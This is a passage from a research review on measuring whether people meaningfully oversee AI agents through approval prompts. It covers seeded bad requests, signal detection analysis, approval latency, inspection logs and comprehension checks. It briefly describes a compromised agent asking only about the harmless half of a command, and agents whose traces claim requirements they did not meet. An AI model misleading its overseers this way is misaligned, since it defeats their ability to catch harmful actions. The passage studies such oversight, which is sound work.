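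Hossain and colleagues were most interested in the last step, from the log to the consequence display, because the two contain identical facts. After they adjusted for task type, task length, trial order, and differences between people and between scenarios, the approval rate for bad requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the log. The 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so it includes zero. The adjusted approval rate for legitimate requests was 1.7 points lower, with an interval from 10.9 points lower to 7.5 points higher. The researchers did not preregister their analyses and describe them as exploratory.

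The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description, 38.6 with the log and 33.2 with the consequence display. Scores on questions about what the action would do rose from 57.1% with the short description to 76.7% with the log and 81.7% with the consequence display. The consequence display did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps, where people approved 7 of 30 bad requests with either prompt. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how such a violation happens.

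### Careful people and careful moments

The d′ values in the table pool the decisions of 20 people as if one person had made them, which can distort the result. Suppose half of a group, like Ben, deny 98% of bad requests and 50% of good ones, and the other half deny 50% of bad requests and 2% of good ones. Everyone has a d′ of about 2, but the group as a whole denies 74% of bad requests and 26% of good ones, which gives a d′ of only 1.3. Morey et al. (2008) show that more data does not remove this kind of distortion, and that pooling different test items can also cause it. Stanislaw and Todorov accept pooling only for people with similar sensitivity and bias, and nobody has shown that the volunteers meet this condition.

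Scoring each volunteer separately would not solve the problem, because each saw only six legitimate requests. If everyone with the short description had the same false-denial rate of 8.3%, 59% of them would deny none of the six, and their d′ would depend heavily on the correction for extreme rates.

A study that gives each person only one planted request can't measure individual differences. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, 13.6% denied the planted command. The study would get the same result if 13.6% of testers checked every command and the rest checked none, or if every tester checked about one command in seven. Only in the first case could a company assign risky work to its careful reviewers.

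Seeding a second command would distinguish a careful minority from a group in which everyone pays attention now and then. With a careful minority, 13.6% of testers, or 143 people, would deny both commands. If everyone paid attention now and then, only 1.8%, or about 19 people, would deny both, and another 23.5% would deny exactly one. A real group would probably fall somewhere in between. The comparison works only if the second command is as hard to spot as the first and denying the first doesn't put the tester on guard.

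Differences between commands complicate this further. Suppose 13.6% of the planted commands were so blatant that everybody denied them, and nobody denied the rest. Users shown two planted commands at random would again deny both 1.8% of the time, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that everyone pays occasional attention. To distinguish differences between people from differences between commands, she needs to show each person several planted commands and show each command to many people.

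She can then fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates differences between people and between requests at the same time. In its signal detection form, the model for person i and request j is

z(P(deny)) = −cᵢ + d′ᵢ × s + wⱼ

where s is ½ for a bad request and −½ for a legitimate one, and w allows some requests to look more suspicious than others of the same kind. When w is 0, this is just the two earlier formulas rearranged. Each person has their own c and d′, and the model assumes that these values scatter around a group average. It estimates the average and the scatter together, and it pulls the estimate for someone with few decisions towards the average. This is useful because a person who happened to deny all of three seeds is probably less exceptional than the raw score suggests.

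*A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) recommends such models for lie-detection research, which has long relied on the percentage of correct answers, a measure that can mix accuracy with bias. Vuorre and Zloteanu (2023) provide the accompanying code under the same title. Hossain and colleagues and Yan both used mixed-effects models in which each participant and each scenario or action had its own baseline. This keeps a few unusual people or one odd request from making a result look more certain than it is. But neither model gives each participant a separate d′, so neither shows whether a few people accounted for most of the discrimination.

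### How many seeds and how many people

Someone who denies 20 seeds out of 20 may still miss bad actions fairly often. A person who misses 14% of them in the long run has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 20, so 14% is the conventional upper limit on the miss rate after such a record. The limit is 39% after six out of six, the highest score possible for any volunteer in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Getting the limit below 5% requires 59 seeds without a miss, and getting it below 1% requires 299.

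No realistic session has room for 59 bad requests, because if they are to make up 2% of the total, the session needs 2,950 requests. Researchers can therefore usually say much more about a group than about any one member. The false-denial rate is easier to estimate, since every session includes plenty of legitimate requests.

Several answers from one person also carry less information than the same number of answers from different people. If each person gives m answers and the correlation between two answers from the same person is ρ, the effective number of answers is roughly the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if each person gives six answers and ρ is 0.2, which is only a guess for approval prompts, 120 answers carry about as much information as 60 answers from different people.

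The number of people a study needs depends mostly on the size of the difference it is meant to find. Suppose a study compares two groups, shows each person one seed, and uses the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. It needs about 103 people per group to distinguish a detection rate of 17% from one of 5%, which are roughly the rates Anthropic reports for testers early in a session and after 50 or more prompts. A company testing whether a redesigned prompt raised detection from 13.6% to 20% would need about 530 people per group, or slightly more in total than Anthropic's entire sample.

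By the same formula, distinguishing the chronological log's 67.5% detection rate from the consequence display's 75.8% requires about 455 independent decisions on bad requests per prompt. Hossain and colleagues had 120 per prompt, and these were not independent. If the correlation were 0.2, they would have needed about 150 people per prompt instead of 20, so the wide interval around their last comparison is to be expected.

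### Harm prevented and work interrupted

Neither d′ nor c measures how much good a reviewer does, which also depends on how many requests are bad. If a fraction b of N requests is bad (the base rate), a reviewer stops N × b × H bad actions and blocks N × (1 − b) × F legitimate ones. The next table applies the rates from the study by Hossain and colleagues to 1,000 requests.

| Base rate | Bad actions stopped, short description | Legitimate actions denied, short description | Bad actions stopped, consequence display | Legitimate actions denied, consequence display |
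|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 225 of 500 | 42 | 379 of 500 | 71 |
| 2% | 9 of 20 | 82 | 15 of 20 | 139 |
| 0.1% | 0.45 of 1 | 83 | 0.76 of 1 | 142 |

At the study's base rate of 50% bad actions, users with the consequence display stop about five more bad actions for each additional legitimate one they refuse. At 2%, they would refuse about nine more legitimate actions for each additional bad one they stop, and at 0.1% about 190. Reading the display also takes time. If every decision took 17 seconds longer, the difference between the two medians, 1,000 requests would take an extra 4.7 hours. That might be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for edits that the user can undo with one command.

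These figures hold only if people would keep the same H and F when bad requests are rare. They probably wouldn't, and in some respects they shouldn't. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people deciding whether to follow an AI's advice, and finds that they do better to accept more of it when the AI is more accurate than they are. The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.77, 2% of the requests she sees are bad, and she weighs missed bad actions and needless denials equally. She makes the fewest mistakes with a c of about 2.2, which means denying only 10% of bad requests and 0.1% of good ones. A c of 0 is right for her only if a missed bad action is 49 times as harmful as a needless denial. Many bad actions surely are, such as leaking a customer database, but a reviewer who has seen only minor ones may have good reason for a high threshold.

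Anthropic's testers may have been in this position, but readers cannot tell because the post does not give their false-denial rate. If the testers denied 0.9% of ordinary prompts, their d′ would be 1.26, the same as that of the volunteers with the short description. The whole gap between the testers' 13.6% catch rate and the volunteers' 45% would then come from the testers' greater reluctance to deny.

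## Approval latency

Approval latency is the time between a request appearing and the user deciding on it. Software can easily record it for every request, without planting test requests. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose that banks use it to help classify their agents. A bank could describe an agent as working under human approval only if its logs showed that people took time over requests and sometimes edited or rejected them. If the logs showed reflexive acceptance, the bank would have to classify the agent as more autonomous. The working draft does not say how short a time counts as reflexive.

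### When the clock starts and stops

Suppose a user is writing an email while a coding agent works in another window. The agent generates an approval request, and the prompt appears 0.4 seconds later, hidden behind the email window. The user switches windows after 94 seconds, starts scrolling through the command at 96.5 seconds, and approves it at 98.2 seconds.

| Start of the clock | Time until the decision |
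|---|---|
| The agent generates the request | 98.2 seconds |
| The software displays the prompt | 97.8 seconds |
| The prompt comes into view | 4.2 seconds |
| The user makes the first input | 1.7 seconds |

The two longest times mostly measure how long the email took. The 4.2 seconds come closest to the time the user had for reading, so a study should start the clock when the prompt's window comes to the front, if the software can detect that. Even this interval shows only that the prompt was visible, since the user may have been looking at something else.

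Hospitals have timed responses to pop-up warnings for years, but their studies start the clock at different points. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) measured the time from when the software generated an alert to when the prescriber dismissed it, for 25,965 warnings about drug interactions. The median was 8 seconds, but the longest time was 4,913 seconds (82 minutes), which presumably included time not spent reading the warning. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) started the clock when the alert appeared on the screen and excluded times over ten minutes. That removes the longest absences, but shorter ones would still count as time spent on an alert.

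Measured latency also depends on when the clock stops. In the hospitals that Elias and colleagues studied, clinicians took a median of 2.2 seconds to accept an alert and 7.1 seconds when they had to type an answer or choose one from a menu. Some of the extra five seconds was probably spent typing and choosing. Similarly, if a user explains why they denied an agent's request and the clock stops when they submit the explanation, denials will look more deliberate than approvals even if both decisions took equally long. Stopping the clock at the first keystroke of the answer avoids most of this problem.

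Users may also check something outside the prompt before they answer. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked doctors who opened alerts about their patients. When they did not then open the patient's record, the alert stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds. The median including time in the record was 64 seconds, though the two figures may cover different alerts. Similarly, a user reviewing an agent's request might open the file that a command would change. A timer that runs only while the prompt is in the foreground would miss the most careful part of that review.

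### A floor from reading speed

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of about 238 words a minute, so a 40-word prompt takes about 10 seconds to read. A user who approves it after 1.5 seconds has had time to read about six words, and even someone who reads twice as fast as average would need five seconds for the whole prompt. Such a quick approval is therefore strong evidence that the user did not read the whole prompt in that time. However, the user may have read relevant information earlier, or one of those six words may have been enough to decide on.

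An approval faster than the minimum time needed to read the prompt is evidence that the user didn't read it, but a slower approval doesn't show that they did. A user who takes 12 seconds may have read every word or may have been doing something else.

The reading-time floor is nearly useless for short prompts. One request in Yan's simulated day, "Read your recent bank transactions", takes 1.3 seconds to read, little more than it takes to notice a prompt and click. The problem is worse with `npm run analyze`, because a user can read all three words and still not know what the script does. Commands also contain paths and options that take longer to read than their word count suggests. A researcher can set a better floor with a pilot study in which people read each prompt and then answer a question about it. The fastest times among people who answer correctly show how quickly someone can understand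 that prompt.

### Precedents in exams, hospitals and browsers

Educational testing has the best-validated method of this kind. When a test does not affect their grades, students sometimes pick answers without reading the questions. Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, set a minimum time for each question: 3 seconds if it had fewer than 200 characters, 10 seconds if it had more than 1,000, and 5 seconds otherwise. They treated anything faster as a rapid guess. These limits are far below the reading floor, since 200 characters are about 33 words and take 8 seconds to read. Limits this low miss many careless answers, but they rarely flag answers from students who were trying.

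Wise and Kong used the answer key to check the method. Rapid guesses were correct about as often as random choices would be, while slower answers were correct much more often. The fast answers evidently did not depend on the content of the question.

A study of approvals can't copy this check directly, because a hasty user presses "approve", which is usually the right answer, rather than choosing at random. The equivalent check, which requires seeded actions, is whether users who decide quickly deny bad requests at a higher rate than good ones. If they don't, their d′ is about zero and the label "rubber-stamping" fits.

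The evidence from hospital alerts is weaker. Elias and colleagues analysed 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics and found that clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts in under 3 seconds. The researchers thought many of these responses were probably habitual, but could not rule out that clinicians recognised a familiar alert and made a proper decision in that time. They also could not determine whether time spent on an alert was related to its effect on care.

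*An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) measured both how long people spent on alerts and whether they responded correctly. The researchers asked 127 university students to enter prescriptions as quickly as possible and told them that the study was about the software's usability. The students first entered 60 prescriptions, of which 10%, 50% or 80% triggered an alert, depending on their group. Everyone then dealt with the same ten alerts. Students in the 10% group spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the 50% and 80% groups. But they were no more accurate. The three groups responded correctly to 86.7%, 91.1% and 86.2% of the alerts, and the researchers found no association between time spent on an alert and a correct response (p = 0.9).

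This is a reason not to treat time as a measure of judgement, but the test had a weakness. Students should have cancelled the prescription for the five relevant alerts and overridden the five irrelevant ones. A student who overrode every alert without reading it would have been right about the irrelevant alerts and wrong about the relevant ones. Haste could therefore have raised accuracy on one half and lowered it on the other, so an analysis of all ten together might show no effect. It would have been better to take only the relevant alerts and compare response times when students cancelled the prescription with those when they overrode the alert.

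Browser warnings provide the largest set of response times. For about a month in spring 2013, Google's Chrome browser recorded how long users who shared usage data spent on SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot verify a website's identity. The clock started when the warning came to the foreground. Of the users who clicked through to the site, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left took up to 3.5 seconds. Users were quickest to click through the most common type of warning, about half of them within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired-certificate warnings.

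These patterns fit the idea that people stop reading warnings they see often. However, the Chrome data didn't show which warnings signaled real attacks. Many SSL warnings come from badly configured servers, so a user who clicked through in one second may have been right to. Decision times also overlapped heavily between users who clicked through and users who left. In Chrome's counts, a cut-off that catches only the fastest 47% of click-throughs also catches about 22% of the people who heeded the warning.

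### Separating fast decisions from slow ones

The simplest way to use latency is to choose a threshold and classify every faster decision as reflexive. This can wrongly flag people who did evaluate the request and miss reflexive approvals that took longer than the threshold.

A mixture model avoids a sharp cut-off. It assumes that the recorded times come from two overlapping groups:

f(t) = π × f_fast(t) + (1 − π) × f_slow(t)

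Here f(t) is the distribution of all times, π is the share of decisions in the fast group, and the other two terms are the distributions of times within each group. Response times usually have a long tail of slow answers, so researchers often assume that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The model estimates π and the shape of both groups from the data, and can then estimate the probability that each decision belongs to the fast group.

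Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of decisions are reflexes with a median time of 1.5 seconds and 40% are evaluations with a median of 8 seconds, and that the standard deviations of their log times are 0.4 and 0.6, respectively. A 3-second threshold would miss 4% of the reflexes and wrongly flag 5% of the evaluations. Under the mixture model, the probability that a decision is a reflex is 96% at 2 seconds, 66% at 3 seconds and 3% at 5 seconds.

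These low error rates depend on the gap between the two medians. If users are experienced and the commands are familiar, the median evaluation time might be 3 seconds instead of 8. The same threshold would then flag half of all evaluations, and about a quarter of flagged decisions would be genuine evaluations.

A mixture model will also find two groups when the cause is unrelated to attention. Short and long requests can produce a fast and a slow group even if users read every word. The researcher should therefore fit the model to requests of similar length or include length in it. The model only separates fast approvals from slow ones, so interpreting the fast group as rubber-stamping requires separate evidence.

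To estimate how often latency misclassifies decisions, a researcher needs some decisions that are already known to be evaluated or rubber-stamped. She could ask some participants to approve a set of prompts without reading them and others to read each prompt and explain it afterwards. This would show how much the two groups' response times overlap, though people following instructions may be faster or slower than they would be in their own work.

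### Fast but careful, slow but careless

Agents often explain what they are about to do before they ask for permission. A user who reads the explanation as it appears may decide before the prompt appears, then approve the request in under a second. Latency measured from the prompt excludes that reading time. The log should therefore include when the explanation appeared and whether it was on screen, although these data don't show whether the user read it.

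Experts cause a similar problem. A programmer who has seen `npm test` a thousand times recognises it at a glance. Her half-second approval is still a response to the content of the request, and she might stop if the command were different. The only way to distinguish her from someone who approves every request is to change the command and see whether she still approves it.

Long latencies can be just as misleading. A user who goes to lunch and approves the request on returning will have a very long latency but may have given the request no thought. Excluding very long latencies helps, but latency alone cannot distinguish a user who reads the request for 20 seconds from one who looks out of the window for 20 seconds.

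When requests queue, measured approval times can be too long or too short. Suppose five requests appear together, and the user reads them all for 20 seconds and then approves them half a second apart. Timing each decision from when its request appeared gives at least 20 seconds for every one, though the user spent only about four seconds on each request. Timing each from the previous decision gives 20 seconds for the first and half a second for each of the others, so four careful approvals look reflexive. It is safer to treat the five as a single batch and record the total time and the total amount of text.

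Finally, people can read slowly and still not understand. In the four-interface study by Hossain and colleagues, people took about five seconds longer with the chronological log than with the consequence display (95% interval 0.1 to 11 seconds). Yet 77.5% of decisions were correct with the log and 80.8% with the consequence display. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the extra time clearly didn't improve accuracy much. People probably spent some of that time working out how the log entries were connected.

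### Why times from different studies do not form a scale

Median decision times in the four-interface study ranged from 16.3 seconds with the short description to 38.6 seconds with the log. In Yan's study, the people who reviewed every action spent an average of 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or about 7.9 seconds on each. They were faster but not necessarily less careful, since they denied 59.6% of the excessive actions, while the people who saw the short description in the four-interface study denied 45.0% of the bad ones.

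Yan reports a mean, while Hossain and colleagues report a median. A few long pauses can raise a mean but barely affect a median, so the median in Yan's study was probably even lower. Neither paper defines when timing started and stopped. Hossain and colleagues also asked people about their confidence and understanding, so their figure may include the time spent answering those questions.

The amount of reading also differed. Yan's descriptions were mostly five to ten words long, with the amount, recipient or data shown alongside, so 7.9 seconds left several seconds for thought. A log of up to 12 steps takes much longer to read. Subtracting the minimum reading time for each prompt would improve the comparison, but the tasks would still differ, as would the difficulty of recognising the bad requests.

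Even within Yan's study, averages depend on which requests people see. When a model handled eight of the actions and referred the other ten to the participant, people spent an average of 120 seconds in total, or 12 seconds per prompt. People who reviewed all 18 actions averaged less time per prompt, but they may have been just as careful. If they also spent 12 seconds on each of those ten actions, they had 22 seconds left for the other eight, or less than 3 seconds each. Those eight were mostly routine steps, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, for which 3 seconds may well be enough.

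### Comparing a user's times with each other

Latency is more informative when the comparison is between decisions by the same person. Someone who usually takes 9 seconds over a 40-word prompt and now takes 1 second has changed her behaviour, whatever her reading speed. A simple model of this is

ln(tᵢⱼ) = aᵢ + b × wordsⱼ + gᵢ × riskⱼ + error

where tᵢⱼ is the time that person i takes over request j. The term aᵢ is the person's usual pace, b is the effect of the length of the prompt, and gᵢ shows how much the person slows down for riskier requests.

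A personal baseline for approval time needs to be recent. When the Duke hospitals introduced a new alert about high blood pressure, clinicians spent a median of 10 seconds on it in the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. A baseline from the first weeks would have made nearly everyone seem careless later, though some of the change must have come from knowing the wording. A personal baseline also can't identify someone who has never read a prompt, because all of that person's times are equally short.

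The term gᵢ addresses this, because a rubber-stamper has no reason to slow down when the content is risky. Clinicians at Duke spent a median of 5.2 seconds on alerts about patient safety and 2.6 seconds on other alerts, which suggests that they noticed the difference. However, Elias and colleagues point out that the safety alerts were also rarer, possibly harder to interpret, and more likely to require a typed answer or a changed order. An experiment can hold these things constant by giving the risky and the safe request the same length, layout and buttons.

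The clearest sign that users are evaluating requests may be that they take longer on ambiguous requests than on both obviously safe and obviously dangerous ones. A programmer may deny `rm -rf /` at a glance and spend much longer on a command that reads a settings file, so response time probably won't rise steadily with danger.

Latency is more useful when a study includes seeded actions, because it can help explain why participants approve the harmful ones. In the online shop, some participants will approve both the upload of the harmless test report and the upload of the stolen passwords. If they take equally long over both, there is no sign that they noticed the difference. If they take ten seconds longer over the passwords, they probably noticed something and either misunderstood it or decided to accept the risk. A more noticeable warning might help the participants who didn't slow down,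 but those who did would need a better explanation.

With enough seeded requests, a researcher can also calibrate response times by sorting all decisions into bands, such as under 2 seconds, 2 to 5 seconds and over 5 seconds, and calculating the detection rate and the false-denial rate in each. If users who answer in under 2 seconds deny 3% of bad requests and 3% of good ones, they are not telling the two apart at that speed. General reading speed could not establish this for these particular users and prompts. The researcher should repeat the test before applying the bands to another product.

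Higher detection in the slower bands would not prove that more time produces better decisions, because people often slow down after they notice something odd. To test whether time itself helps, the researcher would have to assign it at random, for instance by disabling the "approve" button for five seconds for half of the participants. She would then have to rely on the detection rate, because the delay makes even rubber-stamped approvals slow.

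Users who know they are being timed can delay an approval to make it look considered. For example, a bank employee who learns that quick approvals count against her department can wait ten seconds before pressing the button. Hsu and colleagues suggest that, besides measuring approval times, the bank periodically inject incorrect actions, which she would not catch merely by waiting, and intercept them before they take effect.

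## Signs of inspection and understanding

Researchers can record what users do before they decide on a request, such as opening its details or running a test, and can ask them what the agent is about to do. Both methods come closer to measuring judgement than approval latency does, although people can inspect a request at length and still approve a bad one.

### Comparing what people checked with what they needed to check

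The simplest measure is how many details a user opens. Many agents hide long commands or file changes behind a link, and the software can log every click. But a user may open the details without reading them, and the details may be irrelevant to whether the request is safe.

Counting how many items a user opens can mislead, because only some of them show what the command does. In the browser game, `npm run analyze` runs a stored script, so to judge it a user has to open the project file that defines "analyze" and then the script itself. A user who instead opens the project's introduction, the latest test results, the list of changed files and the agent's earlier messages has opened twice as many items without learning what the command does.

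Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and their colleagues in Berlin developed a better measure in research on people who supervise automated machinery. Definitions of complacency, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, generally require that a person monitors a system less than some standard demands, and that failures follow. The Berlin group set that standard separately for each decision. Before the experiment, the researcher works out which pieces of information a person must see to judge the case, and then calculates

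V = required items opened before the decision / all required items

V is 1 for the user who opened the two files and 0 for the one who opened four others.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid usually named the fault and recommended a repair. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs stayed hidden until a student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the log showed which readings each student had opened. The aid diagnosed eleven faults correctly, missed two, and misdiagnosed the last. Of the 23 students in the analysis, 17 ordered the wrong repair for that last fault. Over the first nine faults, these students had checked an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for the six who caught the error.

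However, about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to disprove it. This was more common in a later experiment, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Of 42 students with an aid, 18 followed its one wrong diagnosis, and 11 of those 18 had opened all the necessary readings. The readings were clear enough to identify the fault, since 13 of 14 students without an aid diagnosed it correctly.

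This second experiment also distinguished readings needed to check a diagnosis from those that were merely useful. Over the session, students looked at fewer of the useful readings but kept opening about 94% of the necessary ones. Someone counting only total clicks would have concluded that students were growing careless, when they had mostly learned what they could skip.

A low V is more informative than a high one. A user who never opened the script behind `npm run analyze` can't have based her decision on its contents unless she already knew them, but a user could also open it without taking anything in.

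For approval prompts, the list of required items depends partly on the user. A programmer who knows that the next build recreates the `dist` folder can approve its deletion without opening anything, while a beginner needs to look. The method also works best when each item sits behind its own click. Checking then takes more work than in a prompt that shows everything at once, so some users will check less.

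### When people test the wrong thing

Programmers can also check an agent's work by running it, and a log of their tests has the same weakness as a log of their clicks. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this with 36 participants, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code contained a silent defect that passed the automated checks supplied with the task. In the last two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. Participants had to pass these checks before submitting, but the instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

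Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 tasks that had silent defects and usable outcomes. In one task, the program had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

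To see where checking failed, the researchers combined the software's logs with the test code participants wrote and their messages to the agent, then worked out how far each participant got in each task.

| What the participant did | Silent-defect tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automated checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
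| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without a targeted test, bringing the total to 28. Counting any extra check as a sign of oversight would have put the oversight rate at 92%. But in 23 tasks the checks were generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. In five others, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant, much like the students in Berlin who opened every reading and still ordered the wrong repair.

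These counts depend on the researchers' reading of what each participant was trying to test. One researcher coded all the material, and a second independently coded about a quarter of it and agreed 75% of the time. The method also misses anyone who spots a problem by silently reading the code. The last row partly measures programming skill, because four participants recognised a defect but did not manage to fix it, whereas someone at a permission prompt only has to press "deny".

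Skill probably affected the earlier steps too. Participants who described themselves as beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### Time, pauses and eye movements

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks that they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed the defect. Finding a defect adds time, because the participant then has to work out the cause, correct the code and run it again. The difference therefore doesn't show that people who take longer find more defects. The same two averages would result if everyone had examined the code equally carefully for 5.8 minutes and repairs had taken another five.

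The control-room experiments show how to separate the two explanations. Bahner and colleagues measured how thoroughly students checked the first nine faults, before the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Students who later caught the error had checked more thoroughly, and catching it couldn't have caused that earlier checking. Thoroughness therefore predicted success, at least in this small sample. Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, found that while the aid was right, students who later caught its error spent no longer on each reading than those who missed it. Those who caught it slowed down only when a reading contradicted the aid, so at least part of their extra time was probably a result of noticing the problem.

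In a coding study, the researcher could similarly stop timing when a participant first shows suspicion, for example by asking the agent about refunds. She could also test whether people who spend longer on correct code catch more defects elsewhere.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded typing. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks they resolved, compared with 43% in tasks they missed. This fits the idea that people stop typing to read and think, and it is a reason not to treat frequent typing as a sign of engagement. The direction of cause is again uncertain, because someone who has just found a defect may pause to think about how to fix it.

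Participants wore eye-tracking glasses. Across all silent-defect tasks, their gaze settled on fewer points per minute in the tasks they resolved (147) than in those they missed (167). But among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, the rate was about seven points per minute higher in the resolved task. The first pattern may therefore reflect differences between people who found many defects and people who found few. After adjusting for task length and other factors, the researchers found only weak evidence that the same person's rate differed between resolved and missed tasks.

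These gaze measures describe how the eyes moved, not whether they rested on the faulty line. For a permission prompt, it would be more useful to record whether the user looked at the address a file was being sent to. That record could show that she never saw the address, but even a long look wouldn't prove that she understood it.

Physiological signals were even less useful. The pulse sensor in the glasses was too noisy to analyse, and heart and breathing measures from a smartwatch did not reliably distinguish the three kinds of task from one another, or resolved defects from missed ones. Averages over a whole task could have hidden a brief reaction, so a more precise measurement might still find something.

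### Confidence and self-reported care

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed the silent defect. Confidence was also a poor guide to how hard a defect was to spot. Only one of 12 participants resolved the defect in a task about class timetables, where the agent's code merged back-to-back classes, yet average confidence was 4.1. Nine of 12 resolved the defect in the refund task, where average confidence was 4.5.

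People who found and repaired the defect were highly confident, with good reason, but people who missed it were nearly as confident. A company that relied on a reviewer's confidence to decide which work needed a second look would let most of these errors through.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more informative. When a participant gave a higher rating than she usually did, she had generally also spent longer and run the code more often than usual. But someone who habitually answered 4 was not detectably more thorough than someone who habitually answered 3, perhaps because they used the scale differently. Researchers should therefore subtract each person's average from that person's ratings before using them.

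The 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they resolved. But they gave the rating after the task, when they knew they had found something, so some may have inferred from their success that they had been careful. Asking for the rating before telling people whether anything was wrong would avoid this only for those who hadn't already found the defect.

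More evidence on screen can raise confidence without helping people find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that browses the web, runs code, and shows users a trace, a record of its steps with screenshots. In the first study, people asked the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent guessed the child's ticket price because it couldn't find it, and only three of the users noticed.

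The second study tried three ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when the summary listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the formats may not explain the whole gap. Several participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A reviewer who checks only whether the agent's plan is sensible will miss errors made in following it, such as misreading a price on one page.

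For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new interface and 35 of 48 with the old one. The reported averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that they rejected two correct answers with the old one and none with the new one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the old one. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for this increase runs from almost nothing to very large. One possible cause is that the new interface put green ticks beside requirements the agent claimed to have met, including those it had not.

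Even independent research can make people more confident in a wrong answer. In the main experiment in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), people evaluated an AI system's answers and then looked for information online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the incorrect ones, even though their searches would look like diligent checking in a log.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a simple method of reviewing AI answers had seemed to help. They suspect that people answered the question themselves when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. A user might similarly deny the dangerous commands she recognises and approve all the others. She would do well in a study whose seeded actions are all familiar, so the study also needs some that she can recognise as dangerous only by looking something up.

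### Asking what the agent is about to do

A researcher can ask users to state what they think will happen, instead of inferring their understanding from clicks and tests. Sabri's *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, proposes that users type a plain-language prediction of the agent's action before they can approve it. The researcher compares the prediction with what the agent does, rather than with the agent's description of it. Planted actions include commands with a hidden change to one setting, misleading summaries, and swapped software packages. Sabri also plans to count how often people flag harmless requests.

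In the online shop, the bad request uploads the file of database passwords to an outside address. A scorer could give one point each for the upload, the file and the destination. A user who predicted "It uploads the test report to our server" would earn one point out of three, which would show that they had guessed from context. The same answer would earn full marks if the agent were uploading the test report to that server, so predictions are most informative when the obvious guess is wrong.

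A careful user may still make a wrong prediction if the prompt doesn't show a side effect, as with `cargo build`. Someone may also predict correctly but decide badly, for example by writing that the passwords will go to an outside address and then approving the upload.

The larger difficulty is that asking for a prediction changes the behavior it is meant to measure. A user who would normally approve without reading now has to read, or at least make up an answer. If she then catches eight of ten planted actions, the result measures how well she reviews when the software makes her stop and think, and may be weak evidence about her ordinary approvals. Researchers can estimate this effect by assigning some participants to an ordinary prompt that doesn't ask for a prediction, then comparing the two groups' detection and false-denial rates.

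Sabri's design includes such a group. A third group answers verification questions that the agent writes, so the study can test whether a compromised agent can use its questions to mislead the user. A malicious agent might, for example, ask only about the harmless half of a command. Sabri also describes a pilot in high-school computer science classes. The abstracts for both projects describe the design but give no results.

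Comprehension questions asked after a decision don't affect that decision, but the first one will put people on guard for later requests. The prompt should disappear before the question appears so that people can't look up an answer they didn't know when they decided. In the four-interface study of approval prompts, scores on such questions and the detection rate both rose as the prompts became more informative.

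Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing. If a share u of people know the answer and the rest choose at random among k options, the expected score is

p = u + (1 − u) / k

If users who don't know the answer to a four-option question guess at random, a score of 60% means that only about 47% knew it. The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. "Where will this file go?" tests whether the user noticed the destination, while "Did you see that the file will go to an outside address?" tells the user what it is.

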